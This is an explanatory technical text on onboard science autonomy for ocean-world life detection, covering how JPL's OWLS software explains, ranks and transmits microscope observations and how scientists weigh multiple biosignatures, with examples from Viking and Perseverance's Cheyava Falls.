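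Real software would be slower. HELM's predictions took 0.2 seconds per video on the field computer. Multiplying that by 640 gives 128 seconds, about as long as the whole program takes. That estimate is probably far too high, because much of the 0.2 seconds is likely fixed overhead that an explanation would not repeat for every step. Still, the gap between milliseconds and two minutes is a good reason to measure an explanation method on the actual processor before including it in a mission plan.

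Sampling methods work with any type of model. One estimates Shapley values from a random selection of feature orderings. Each ordering takes about 23 predictions, and halving the error takes about four times as many orderings. LIME also needs thousands of predictions for its artificial examples. Both methods can give slightly different answers on each run, so engineers would have to record the starting value of the random-number generator to reproduce a result.

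A small decision tree needs no separate calculation, because the answers that led to its prediction are the explanation.

Saliency maps for neural networks also take less computation than their complexity might suggest. A basic gradient method runs the network once to make the prediction, then works backwards to find how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. The two passes together take about three times as long as a prediction alone. More elaborate versions repeat the process for perhaps 50 altered images, which takes about as long as 150 predictions. Gradient methods do not work on random forests, because a small change in a feature usually leaves a forest's output unchanged.

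Memory could be a bigger obstacle. To work backwards, the software has to keep every layer's results, which it could otherwise discard. A single layer that produces 32 images of 1,024 by 1,024 values, at four bytes per value, needs 134 megabytes. Some chips that speed up neural networks support only the forward pass, so they could make the predictions but not the maps.

A common way to estimate uncertainty with neural networks is to train several and measure how much they disagree. Five networks need five times the computing and storage of one, and sending a new version from Earth takes five times as long. A random forest already contains many trees, so the software can measure their disagreement with almost no extra computing. However, the result can be falsely reassuring. If a particle moves faster than anything in the training data, every tree may put it in the same group as the fastest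 known swimmers, and the measured uncertainty will be low.

### Neural networks on newer chips

Faster processors weaken Wagstaff and colleagues' 2019 case against neural networks. NASA lists onboard accelerators for machine learning among the trends in small-spacecraft computing. Recently measured models for CubeSats (small satellites built from 10-centimetre cubes) took 3 to 30 milliseconds and less than 7 millijoules per prediction. If a gradient map took three times as long as the slowest of these predictions, explaining all 300 frames of a video would take about 27 seconds. However, those models analyse images of Earth, and a network that could find faint cells in a hologram might be much larger.

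Accelerators can speed up some networks and slow down others. On the Snapdragon 855, the neural-network accelerator ran a model for radar images 20 times faster than the main processor, but it was three times slower at working out the mixture of materials in a single pixel. Engineers ran models on Snapdragon boards aboard the International Space Station and got the same results as on the ground. This result is encouraging for missions near Earth but is weak evidence for Europa, because the station receives less radiation than many satellites do.

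### The cost of sending an explanation

The size of an explanation depends mainly on the type of input. HELM's classifier uses 23 features, so SHAP produces 23 numbers for each track, or 92 bytes at four bytes per number. The Orbilander's link could send these in about 0.02 seconds. Explanations for 19 tracks would add less than 0.3% to HELM's smaller bundle.

A saliency map has a value for every pixel. At one byte per pixel, the map for a full frame of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels would be 4.2 megabytes, nearly three times the size of HELM's larger bundle, and would take more than 16 minutes to send. Maps for all 300 frames would take up as much space as the original video, so scientists would be better off with the video.

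A mission could send smaller maps. Dividing the frame into a 32-by-32 grid would reduce the map to about one kilobyte, but each square would cover 64 by 64 pixels, large enough to contain a whole cell. A full-resolution map of a 200-by-200-pixel crop would take up 40 kilobytes, as much as another crop of the same size at one byte per pixel. A biologist might well find a second view of the particle more useful.

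### Recomputing the explanation on Earth

For a classifier like HELM's, the lander does not need to calculate or send any explanation. The ground team would have an identical copy of the model, having trained it before upload, and could calculate the features from the track coordinates in each bundle. The team could then explain a decision in four steps.

1. It recalculates the 23 features from the track coordinates.
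2. It runs its copy of the classifier on those features.
3. It compares the resulting probability with the one the lander sent.
4. If the two match, it computes SHAP values or any other explanation it wants.

The coordinates are already part of the summary, so the explanation uses no extra downlink. Computing power is no longer a problem either. A single core of a 3 gigahertz desktop computer could run the 839 billion steps for exact Shapley values in about five minutes, again assuming one step per cycle. Scientists could also try explanation methods invented after launch.

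The comparison in step 3 can also reveal problems with the onboard model. A mismatch might mean that the lander was using an older version of the model or that radiation had changed a value in its memory. An explanation computed on board could not reveal either problem as easily, because it would be based on the same outdated or corrupted model.

The copy has to match in every detail that affects the result. Suppose a tree branches on whether a particle's average speed is above 2 pixels per frame. If the lander calculates 2.003 from precise positions but sends rounded ones that give 1.998, the copy will follow the wrong branch. Engineers can avoid this by having the lander calculate its features from the rounded positions it sends. Each bundle also needs a label identifying the model version and settings, including any correction to the probabilities.

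The lander must also send coordinates for all the tracks in a video, even if only one looks interesting. Some features compare a particle with the others around it, so the team could not recalculate them from a single track. If this used too much data, the lander could send averages for the other tracks instead.

The approach also works for some methods that use images or spectra. To reproduce an RX score, scientists need the pixel's spectrum, the average spectrum and the covariance matrix. With 421 wavelengths and four bytes per value, the matrix is about 355 kilobytes, roughly 0.5% of a full observation from Europa Clipper's spectrometer. A neural network that read whole videos would be much harder to check, because scientists would need the whole video to repeat the calculation.

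Onboard explanations are still worth considering when the software has to act before the next contact. For example, a lander might use a warning score to decide whether to measure a sample again before discarding it. The flight processor would have to be able to compute the score, but the lander would need to send only the score and the decision.

Recomputing cannot explain decisions about observations that stay on the spacecraft. A mission could reduce this problem by sending a video's track coordinates even when it does not send the images. Coordinates for 200 videos would use about 30% of a five-hour contact, and scientists could then see why the classifier had given each track a low probability. This would not help with a cell that the tracker had missed, because the lander would have no coordinates for it.

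## Ranking observations for transmission

When a lander has more summary bundles than it can send in one contact, the order of the queue determines which ones scientists see. The OWLS team wrote a program to rank the bundles, Joint Examination for Water-based Extant Life (JEWEL). It uses three values that HELM and FAME calculate for every video.

- The Science Utility Estimate (SUE) is a number that measures how closely an observation matches what the scientists want to find.
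- The Diversity Descriptor (DD) is a short list of measured properties that JEWEL uses to judge how much one observation differs from others.
- The Data Quality Estimate (DQE) is a number that lowers an observation's rank when it fails instrument or data checks.

JEWEL combines these values with arithmetic simple enough to do by hand, so anyone who has the values can work out why it ranked one video above another.

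### Scoring a video

HELM gives a high SUE to videos in which it followed probable swimmers for a long time, because those videos give scientists the most to examine. It multiplies each track's swimming probability by the number of frames the track lasted, then adds up the results for five tracks:

$$\text{SUE}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}P_i\,d_i}{5n}$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that track $i$ shows a swimmer, $d_i$ is the track's duration in frames, and $n$ is the number of frames in the video. A video scores 1 only if five swimmers, each identified with certainty, stay in view throughout. The tracks below are invented and assume a standard 300-frame video.

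| Track | Probability | Frames | Probability × frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 300 | 270 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 200 | 160 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 150 | 105 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | | | 645 |

Dividing 645 by 1,500 gives a SUE of 0.43.

If the tracker mixes up drifting grains in a video with no organisms and produces five false tracks, each with a probability of 0.5 and lasting 120 frames, the total is 300 and the SUE is 0.20. A video with one real swimmer, tracked throughout with complete certainty, would also score 0.20 if nothing else in it looked like swimming. The two organisms at Mono Lake were in view for only 12 seconds, or 180 frames, so each could have added at most 0.12 to its video's score.

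A video with a single swimmer scores low because the formula divides by five. That suits the OWLS team's assumption that a sample containing life will contain several organisms. A mission that expected very few cells could score each video on its best track alone. A swimmer identified with certainty and in view for 180 frames would then score 0.60, and the video of false tracks would still score 0.20. But one confident mistake could send an empty video to the top of the queue.

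Wronkiewicz and colleagues describe the chosen tracks in one place as those with the five highest scores and in another as those with the five highest probabilities. Suppose the video in the table had a sixth track with a probability of 0.45 that lasted all 300 frames. Its probability times its length is 135, which is higher than the product for three of the other tracks, so the first rule would include it and raise the SUE to 0.49. The second rule would leave the SUE at 0.43. To reproduce the ranking, a ground team would need to know which rule the lander was using.

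FAME's SUE is the median brightness of the glowing particles it tracks, so it favours videos of mostly bright particles over a video with one very bright cell among many faint particles. For example, a median would have done little to raise the ranking of Mono Lake's rare, unusually coloured particles. The team's design called for the score to reflect swimming as well, but the published definition includes only brightness.

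### How closely the ranking matched human labels

To test the ranking, Wronkiewicz and colleagues calculated HELM's SUE for 41 laboratory videos. They then calculated a "true" SUE for each video from the tracks that people had labelled, and compared the two orders using Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of videos that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones have a tau of about 0.

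HELM ranked the 41 videos much better than chance, with a Kendall's tau of 0.529. If there were no ties, it put about 627 of the 820 possible pairs in the right order and 193, or nearly one in four, in the wrong order. If the rankings had been unrelated, a result this strong would have occurred about once in a million tests.

Tau also weights all ranking mistakes equally. Swapping the two worst videos lowers it as much as swapping the last video that fits in the contact with the first one left out, but only the second swap changes which videos scientists receive. A mission with room for ten videos would learn more by counting how many of the ten best were in HELM's top ten.

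The test probably overstates how well the software performs. The "true" scores use the same formula as HELM's scores, so the test shows how well HELM measures tracks but not whether the formula identifies the most valuable videos. Wronkiewicz and colleagues also call the 41 videos training data and do not report whether they excluded each video from the classifier's training before ranking it.

They examined three of the videos in detail.

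| Video | Labelled by people | HELM's tracks | HELM's SUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | One swimmer, in view for nearly the whole video | Many with probabilities of 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 too high |
| Typical | Ten swimmers, the top five in view for 100 to 250 frames | Similar durations, with probabilities of 0.6 to 0.8 | About right |
| Faint swimmers on slow curves | Ten swimmers, the top five in view for all 300 frames | Top five lasting about 200 frames, with probabilities of 0.4 to 0.6 | Much too low |

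The figures reported by Wronkiewicz and colleagues suggest that HELM could have ranked a video with one swimmer above a video with ten faint ones, although the researchers consider the crowded video's inflated score too small to push out videos of real interest. One swimmer in view for nearly the whole video gives a true SUE of about 0.2, so HELM's score for the crowded video would be 0.3 to 0.4. The video of faint swimmers has a true SUE of 1, but five tracks lasting 200 frames with probabilities of 0.5 would give it a score of only 0.33.

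### Discounting near-duplicates

To keep near-duplicates from filling a contact, JEWEL lowers the score of any observation that resembles one the lander has already sent.

HELM's DD contains the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the particles' size, speed and distance travelled from start to finish, nine numbers in all. JEWEL compares observations by converting the difference between their DDs into a similarity, which is 1 if the DDs are identical and falls towards 0 as the difference grows. The properties first need a common scale, because particles in the laboratory videos measured up to about 100 pixels while typical speeds were around 1 pixel per frame, and size would otherwise almost entirely determine the result.

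JEWEL then calculates a diversity factor for each observation:

$$\text{diversity factor}=1-\alpha\,s_{\max}$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the observation's greatest similarity to anything already sent, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1 that the ground team chooses. The final score is

$$\text{score}=\text{SUE}\times\text{diversity factor}\times\text{DQE}$$

For example, videos B and C are of equal quality. B has a SUE of 0.5 but closely resembles an earlier video, with a similarity of 0.9. C has a SUE of only 0.3, but its greatest similarity to any earlier video is 0.2.

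| α | Score of B | Score of C | Sent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.27 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.264 | C |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | C |

B and C score the same when $0.5(1-0.9\alpha)=0.3(1-0.2\alpha)$, at an $\alpha$ of about 0.51. If the lander sent C first with $\alpha$ set to 0.6, a scientist could see that the diversity setting had caused the choice and that any value below 0.51 would have reversed it. A failed quality check could also put C first. With $\alpha$ at 0, a DQE of 0.5 would lower B's score to 0.25, below C's 0.30.

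JEWEL chooses observations one at a time. It adapts maximum marginal relevance, a method that Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein published in 1998 for finding relevant documents that don't repeat one another. After each choice, JEWEL recalculates the remaining scores, so choosing one observation lowers the scores of similar ones. It also records each observation's ranking values and whether the lander has sent it, so it can account for earlier contacts.

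A video's place in the queue can therefore depend on something the lander sent weeks earlier, and scientists need the values for other videos to understand that place. The SUE, DD and DQE together take up about 0.2 kB per video, so the lander could send them for 200 stored videos in about ten seconds at 34 kbit/s. The ground team could then repeat the ranking with different settings and see which videos had narrowly missed being sent during the contact.

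### Exploitation and exploration

A ranking can prioritize more of what scientists already want (exploitation) or observations that show them what else is at the site (exploration). Wronkiewicz and colleagues compared three strategies by using each to choose the top ten of the 41 laboratory videos.

When ranking by SUE alone, JEWEL chose laboratory videos that each showed dozens of clearly swimming *Bacillus subtilis* bacteria. The particles were similar in size and speed across these videos, so several of the ten videos chosen were nearly repeats. When ranking by diversity alone, JEWEL started with a high-SUE video and then repeatedly chose the one that differed most from those already selected. The selection then included natural water from Newport Beach, California, which contained large and fairly fast particles. The balanced ranking kept some of the *Bacillus* videos and added a few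 with large or fast particles.

The balanced ranking used an $\alpha$ of 1, the highest setting. Even then, the formula discounts familiar observations without raising the scores of unfamiliar ones, so a video with a SUE of 0 always scores 0, however strange it is. A completely new kind of video with a SUE of 0.02 would score at most 0.02 and rank below video B, which scores 0.05 after its heavy discount. A mission that wanted to see things the classifier did not recognise would have to rank part of the queue by diversity alone.

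Wronkiewicz and colleagues expect diversity to matter most once a mission has met its main objectives, or if the SUE suits the site poorly. But a team would struggle to notice a poor fit if the lander sent only videos with high SUEs. That is a good reason to include some exploration from the first contact, especially on a mission as short as the 30-day Europa Lander, which might never reach a later phase.

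### What people can see and change

For the Mono Lake test, the OWLS team built an interactive ground report that shows scientists what the lander sent and why. It displays the total SUE of everything sent so far, the quality of each observation and a selection of the summary products. It also plots the DDs so that similar observations appear close together.

The displayed total SUE rises with false positives as well as real finds, so five empty videos that each score 0.20 would add as much to it as one perfect video. The plot compresses nine properties into fewer dimensions, so two observations that appear close together may differ in a property that the plot barely shows.

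When scientists disagree with the ranking, operators can change it during the next contact by replacing a video's SUE with a value of their own or moving the video to a different priority bin. Missions commonly sort data into such bins, and the spacecraft sends everything in one bin before starting the next. In experiments with several life-detection instruments, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (2022) used four classes: transmit now, decisional (data people need to decide what to do next), mandatory and residual.

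Bins let operators use information that the software doesn't have. If they know that one sample came from a fresh crack in the ice, they can put its videos in the top bin whatever the classifier finds. Each bin can also have its own settings, so one could favour likely swimmers and another could favour variety. Operators have to watch the size of the top bin, though, because a five-hour contact gives them time to send only about 53 of HELM's larger bundles. If the top bin contained 60, nothing from the other bins would reach Earth that day.

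To override the ranking, people need to know that a video is worth having. A workshop at the Keck Institute for Space Studies proposed treating a spacecraft partly as a remote data store that scientists could search, as they do archives on Earth. The ranking values could serve as a simple catalogue for such a store. A scientist could search them for videos with unusually large particles, for example, and request one that JEWEL had ranked near the bottom. The catalogue should also record every override, or people might later mistake a colleague's choice for the software's.

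### When the target is too narrow

A SUE measures only the kinds of scientific value included in its definition. HELM's score depends entirely on swimming, so a dense colony of cells that never moved would score close to 0. Rossi and colleagues suggest that a network of seismometers could send recordings of the largest quakes first, using magnitude as a simple proxy for scientific value. That would be a sensible start, but a faint quake of a previously unknown kind would be sent last.

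Scientists would probably have left many discoveries out of such a definition, including Enceladus's plume. Ono and colleagues also list the active volcanoes on Jupiter's moon Io, the plumes on Neptune's moon Triton and the signs of recent geological activity on Pluto.

HELM's DD makes up for only some of this. It describes the whole population of particles in a video, so it is good at distinguishing kinds of water but poor at detecting one strange particle. In a video with 50 tracks, a single very large or fast particle would barely change the 90th percentile. The DD also leaves out shape, so a video of oddly shaped particles with ordinary sizes and speeds would not stand out in JEWEL.

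### When unusual data are only a fault

Broken instruments produce unusual data too. Vibration that makes drifting grains look like swimmers can raise the SUE and make the video look different from earlier ones. The DQE is the only part of the score that counts against such a video.

The DQE is a weighted sum of pass-or-fail checks, and its effect on the ranking depends on the limits and weights, both of which the ground team can change. Suppose a video that passes every check has a DQE of 1, and the vibration check carries a weight of 20%. A shaken video with a SUE of 0.6 would then score 0.48 (0.6 × 0.8) and still go ahead of a clean video with a SUE of 0.43. The vibration check would need a weight of more than about 28% to reverse the order.

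Very large weights could also do harm. A severe penalty for crowding could have ranked the videos of the two Mono Lake swimmers below clear but empty videos. Vibration deserves a heavier weight than crowding because it can create false swimmers throughout a video, whereas a crowded video may still contain a real swimmer that people can find in the motion history image.

Engineers also need to know about faults, even when the affected videos rank low. HELM's quality data are small enough for a lander to send them for every video.

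### Scores from different instruments

JEWEL can produce a single queue for all the OWLS instruments if each one supplies a SUE, a DD and a DQE. But their SUEs measure different things. HELM's runs from 0 to 1, while FAME's is a brightness that depends on the camera. If FAME reported a median brightness of 120 on a camera scale of 0 to 255, its video would rank above anything HELM could produce. According to *Autonomous CE Mass-Spectra Examination (ACME)*, the mass spectrometer's software makes its own estimates of scientific utility and uniqueness.

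Rescaling every SUE to run from 0 to 1 would fix that example but not the underlying problem, because nobody has established that 0.4 for swimming has the same scientific value as 0.4 for amino acids. Comparing percentile ranks within each instrument would put the best of 100 empty videos level with the best of 100 excellent spectra. JEWEL's formula also doesn't account for file size, so a small spectrum and a much larger video bundle with equal scores get equal priority, even if the lander could send several spectra in the time it takes to send the video.

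Newer JPL software lets scientists write such judgements down as rules. *A Flight-Ready Software Platform for Deploying Science Autonomy Onboard Spacecraft* (Wronkiewicz, Doran and colleagues, 2025) describes SYNOPSIS, a program that also ranks data by SUE and DD. A mission team can limit how many products, or how much data, each instrument sends. It can also write rules that raise the scores of related observations, such as a microscope video and a mass spectrum that both show possible signs of life in the same sample. For each rule, the team specifies when it applies, how it changes the score and, optionally, how many times the software may use it. The size of the increase is still a human judgement, but scientists can read the rule and debate it before launch.

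### Ranking by novelty

JPL researchers worked on a similar problem for Mars rovers two decades before OWLS. In *Techniques for Onboard Prioritization of Science Data for Transmission*, Castaño, Anderson and colleagues (2003) used 25 images from a test rover near Flagstaff, Arizona. Their software found 178 rocks in the images and measured the brightness, texture and shape of each. It could rank the images by how closely their rocks matched a target, how unusual the rocks were, or how well they represented the area.

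In one example of ranking by novelty, the software learns a boundary around the features of the rocks it has already examined, then scores each new rock by how far outside the boundary it lies. It ranked an image containing a piece of petrified wood sixth out of 25. Scientists who had been at the site considered this one of the most important rocks in the set, but the geologists who had followed the test remotely had not identified it. A random choice of six images would have had a 24% chance of including it.

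This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because it concerns only one rock. The ranking would also have failed if the link could have carried only five images. Castaño and colleagues ranked each image by its most novel rock, so one remarkable object was enough to move an image up the list. This is the method's main advantage over JEWEL. In HELM, the same approach would let a single strange particle raise an observation's rank, but a single tracking error would raise it just as much.

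Castaño and colleagues also warn against choosing images uniformly when the aim is to represent an area, because common rocks will dominate the selection. If only 2% of images contain a type of rock, ten images chosen at random have an 82% chance of missing it. They propose grouping similar rocks and sending images that cover the different groups. SAE Mobilus' *Onboard Algorithms for Data Prioritization and Summarization of Aerial Imagery* (2013) describes NASA software that similarly sorts images into classes and sends representatives of each.

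### Reserving a random share

Novelty and grouping methods can use only the features their designers chose to measure. Random selection does not depend on those features, so a mission could set aside part of each contact for videos drawn at random from everything in storage, including those that scored low or failed quality checks.

This need not use much of the link. A tenth of a five-hour contact would carry 21 motion history images. After 15 contacts, or about three weeks on Enceladus, scientists would have just over 300 images, enough for a 95% chance of including a signal that appears in one in a hundred, regardless of how the classifier ranked it.

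The random share would also help scientists estimate how much the ranking misses. If they examined 300 random images and found nothing that JEWEL should have sent, they could be about 95% confident that it was overlooking something recognisable in no more than one video in a hundred. If they found three swimmers that the software had ranked near the bottom, they would know that the SUE needed changing and would have three examples to guide the change.

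## Combining lines of evidence for a scientific claim

Even with a perfect ranking, scientists would receive only the most lifelike observations and would still have to decide whether life had produced them. One biosignature, a measurable feature that may indicate life, isn't enough to decide this, because scientists disagree about how to define life even on Earth, as Wronkiewicz and colleagues point out, and non-living processes can imitate any single biosignature. Imitations are harder to rule out on another world, where the main physical processes may differ from those scientists have studied.

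Each of the signals that OWLS looks for has possible non-living sources.

| Signal | What else could produce it | What would help to rule that out |
|---|---|---|
| A particle that seems to swim | Currents, vibration or bubbles | Other particles nearby moved differently at the same moment |
| A particle that glows | Fluorescent minerals, or dye stuck to non-living material | The particle has the shape or inner structure of a cell |
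| Amino acids | Chemistry like that in some meteorites | The mixture differs from what non-living chemistry usually makes |
| More left-handed than right-handed amino acids | Contamination from Earth, or the smaller imbalance found in some meteorites | Several amino acids show a strong imbalance, and a sterile sample shows none |

Amino acids come in mirror-image forms, and living things on Earth build their proteins almost entirely from the left-handed ones. Non-living chemistry usually makes equal amounts of both.

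### Two signals from one particle

OWLS combines motion, fluorescence and chemistry because a nonliving process that mimics one of these signs of life may not mimic the others. Motion is useful because it doesn't depend on what an organism is made of. Swimming has also evolved separately in many organisms on Earth, so it may well have evolved elsewhere.

The two video microscopes film the same water, so scientists can check whether a particle that swims also glows. A particle that does both is much stronger evidence of life than a swimmer and a separate glowing particle in the same video. Suppose that 1% of lifeless grains seem to swim, 1% glow, and the two errors are unrelated. A video of 50 lifeless grains would have about a 16% chance of containing at least one of each, but only a 0.5% chance of containing a grain that did both.

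To match particles between the two microscopes' images, the software or the ground team must know exactly how the images line up. In some early OWLS recordings, the images were misaligned because both microscopes were still in development.

### The Europa Lander table

In June 2016, NASA convened 21 scientists to study a possible Europa lander, with the search for life as its main goal. NASA's *Europa Lander Science Definition Team Report* (2016) has a chapter on assessing potential biosignatures. The proposed instruments would have provided at least nine lines of evidence, which the team planned to combine in a table. Scientists would mark each feature as present or absent, then judge the combination. Kevin Hand of JPL, who helped lead the study, called this "biosignature bingo", according to Mental Floss.

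| Feature | Convincing combination | Unconvincing combination |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant organic molecules | Found | Not found |
| Imbalance between left- and right-handed molecules | Found | Not found |
| Microscopic evidence | Found | Not found |
| Cell patterns | Found | Found |
| Minerals of a kind that organisms make | Not found | Found |

Mental Floss wrote that the convincing combination would establish life "with certainty", which is too strong, because the table can only rule out non-living explanations that don't produce all of the features.

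The team also wanted three samples to confirm any finding. Repetition protects against one contaminated sample, but it can't reveal contamination inside the instruments, which would affect all three. Three positive results could also be hard to get, since a later version of the concept allowed for only five samples. If each had a 30% chance of containing a detectable signal, the lander would have only about a 16% chance of getting at least three positive results, even on a moon with life.

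### Why independence matters

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability with new evidence, shows how much each result adds. For two results, it is

$$\frac{P(L\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\bar L\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(\bar L)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid L)}{P(E_1\mid\bar L)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid L,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid\bar L,E_1)}$$

Here $L$ means that life is present, $\bar L$ that it is absent, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the results. The left side is the odds of life after both results. The right side multiplies the starting odds by one fraction for each result, which is how many times more likely that result is if life is present than if it is absent. The last fraction takes $E_1$ into account. A third result would add another fraction of the same kind.

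Suppose the starting odds that a sample contains life are 1 to 999, a probability of 0.001. Each of three tests gives a positive result for 80% of samples with life and 4% of samples without it, so a positive result is 20 times as likely if life is present. If the tests' errors are independent, three positive results raise the odds to 8,000 to 999, a probability of about 0.89.

If the tests share a source of error, such as a vibrating platform, a lifeless sample that has already given a false positive on one test may have a 40% chance of giving one on the next, instead of 4%. Each later positive result is then only twice as likely if life is present (80% against 40%), so it only doubles the odds of life.

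| Positive results | Probability of life if errors are independent | Probability of life if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Three | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The same three positive results can therefore make life very likely or leave it very unlikely.

An unknown natural process could have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a lifeless moon has some unfamiliar chemistry that always produces all three signals. Even if the tests' other errors are independent, the probability of life falls from 0.89 to about 0.05. Three unrelated false positives would coincide in only 64 of every million lifeless samples, so the unfamiliar chemistry, although unlikely, is a much better explanation than chance. A fourth instrument would help only if that chemistry could not cause a false positive there too.

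The starting odds are also a guess, so scientists could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether they had found life. With odds of 1 to 9, three independent results would give a probability above 0.99, but with odds of 1 to 999,999 they would give less than 0.01.

### What the OWLS instruments share

OWLS has six instruments, but a single fault could affect several of them.

| Shared part | What an error could affect | Possible check |
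|---|---|---|
| Particle tracker | Apparent swimming in both HELM and FAME | Images made without the tracker |
| Water chamber | Motion in both microscopes' videos | Quality checks for vibration and unusual flow |
| Sample preparation | Results from all the instruments | A sterile sample sent through the same equipment |
| Ranking software | Which results scientists see from every instrument | Statistics on all observations, and some chosen at random |

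If HELM and FAME both report swimming, scientists should give that agreement much less weight than two independent results. FAME's measurements of brightness and colour add more, because a tracking error that makes a grain seem to swim wouldn't normally make it glow.

Contamination is a more serious problem. OWLS filters the water and adjusts its saltiness and concentration before dividing it between the microscopes and the chemical instruments. A bacterium from Earth that entered before this point could swim, take up the fluorescent dye and supply left-handed amino acids. Every line of evidence would correctly indicate life, but that life would be from Earth. After the division, OWLS uses heat and pressure to burst any cells in the chemical portion, so a fault at that stage would not affect the microscope results.

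### Viking's conflicting results

Lines of evidence can also conflict, as they did for NASA's two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976. In the labelled-release experiment, each lander added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to a little soil. Microbes that consumed the nutrients would release radioactive gas, and both landers detected gas. When the landers heated the soil to 160 °C before adding the nutrients, the response almost disappeared, as expected if the heat had killed microbes.

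Other results suggested that microbes had not produced the gas. A second dose of nutrients produced no new burst, though a growing population of microbes probably would have released more gas. The landers' mass spectrometers also found no organic molecules that scientists accepted as Martian. Most researchers concluded that a reactive chemical in the soil had broken down the nutrients.

In 2008 the Phoenix lander found perchlorate, a salt that can destroy organic molecules when heated. Viking's mass spectrometers had heated the soil to release its molecules, so the heating may have destroyed any organic ones. That possibility weakened the main evidence against life. But Richard Quinn and colleagues showed in 2013 that radiation can turn perchlorate into compounds that produce gas from the nutrients, which strengthened the non-biological explanation.

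Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat, who ran the experiment, still argued in 2016 that it might have detected life. Wronkiewicz and colleagues cite their paper when they warn that scientists may be unable to defend a lone detection. An instrument's blind spot can also go unnoticed for decades. Scientists did not know about the perchlorate for 32 years, so no analysis on board could have allowed for it.

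### Cheyava Falls

In a more recent case, from 2024, the Perseverance rover examined Cheyava Falls, a patch of reddish mudstone in an ancient river valley on Mars, and found pale spots with dark rims, up to about a millimetre across. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) combined results from several instruments.

| Instrument | What it measures | What it contributed |
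|---|---|---|
| WATSON and SHERLOC's camera | Fine detail | The spots don't follow the layers, so they probably formed after the mud settled |
| PIXL | Chemical elements, using X-rays | The rims are rich in iron and phosphorus, and the centres in iron and sulfur |
| SHERLOC's spectrometer | Molecules, using an ultraviolet laser | The mudstone contains organic carbon |
| Mastcam-Z and SuperCam | Colour and reflected light | The rock contains less of the rusty, oxidised iron than similar rock across the valley |
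| RIMFAX | Buried layers, using radar | The rock lies in layers within the old river channel |

The rims probably contain vivianite, an iron phosphate, and the centres greigite, an iron sulfide. On Earth, microbes can produce both minerals when they consume organic matter using iron or sulfate instead of oxygen. The reaction also removes the rock's red colour.

The results from the different instruments were consistent. Of the four targets the team compared most closely, the one with the strongest organic signal had the most of these minerals and the least oxidised rock, while the one with no detectable organic matter had the least of these minerals and the most oxidised rock. Morgan Cable, a co-author, told The Scientist that combining two completely separate instruments had made the story much more convincing. Four targets are too few to establish a general pattern.

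PIXL and SHERLOC work in such different ways that a single instrument fault is unlikely to explain both results. But the results aren't independent evidence of life, because a single reaction between organic matter and the rusty mud, without any microbes, could explain the iron phosphate, the loss of colour and their link with organic carbon.

Hurowitz and colleagues consider this possibility. Many organic compounds can reduce oxidised iron at 10 to 80 °C without life. The sulfide is harder to explain, because organic matter converts sulfate to sulfide extremely slowly below about 150 to 200 °C, and the rock shows no clear sign of having been that hot. The sulfide could instead have come from a distant volcanic source, but the rover had found no evidence of one.

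The team still doesn't know which organic compounds are present or whether they could drive the reactions. It inferred the minerals from their composition and colour, because the crystals are too small for PIXL to identify by their structure. Scientists also disagree about whether life causes similar spots in rocks on Earth.

Hurowitz and colleagues therefore call the find a "potential biosignature", a feature that is consistent with life but needs more data to determine whether life produced it. They think studying the rover's core sample of the rock in laboratories on Earth offers the best chance of an answer. But in January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund NASA's existing programme to bring the samples back.

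The case also shows that a careful investigation can take a long time. The published observations of this one block span 29 Martian days, nearly as long as the Europa Lander's planned mission. The rover's team could study each result and choose the next measurement, but a team working with a lander over a slow link could do so far less often.

### A scale for confidence

In 2021, James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed the seven-level Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale to help scientists report uncertain findings.

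| Level | What scientists have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have detected a signal that life can produce |
| 2 | The signal is not contamination |
| 3 | Life could produce the signal in that environment |
| 4 | All known non-living sources are implausible there |
| 5 | An additional, independent signal also indicates life |
| 6 | New observations rule out alternatives proposed after the announcement |
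| 7 | Follow-up observations find behaviour that scientists had predicted for that form of life |

The Cheyava Falls evidence arguably meets levels 1 to 3 but not level 4, because non-living chemistry could still explain it. Viking's labelled-release result also falls short of level 4, since perchlorate chemistry could explain it.

Evidence may not arrive in the order of the levels. A lander with several instruments could find a second signal, which belongs at level 5, long before scientists rule out non-living sources of the first. Level 4 requires ruling out only known non-living sources, so scientists might have to lower a rating if someone discovered a new one. Onboard software can help most with levels 1, 2 and 5, by finding signals, processing sterile samples and linking results from different instruments. The other levels depend mainly on experiments and debate on Earth.

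### When the software chooses the evidence

Choosing observations for their resemblance to life creates a selection effect. Scientists can't tell from those observations alone how common lifelike signals are, or whether there are more of them than a lifeless place would produce.

For example, a lander might record 300 videos with 50 particles in each, or 15,000 in all. If the classifier gives a high score to one drifting grain in a thousand, it will find about 15 apparent swimmers on a lifeless moon. The lander would send those first because they look the most lifelike, and scientists would need the total of 15,000 to see that they should expect about 15 by chance. Sixty apparent swimmers would be much harder to attribute to chance.

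Wronkiewicz and colleagues require HELM and FAME to summarise the background of every observation, context they describe as crucial for defending a claim of life. For each video, the lander could send a basic summary containing the number of tracks and how many fell into each of ten probability ranges. At two bytes per number, the summaries for 200 videos would total 4.4 kilobytes, which the Orbilander's link could send in about a second.

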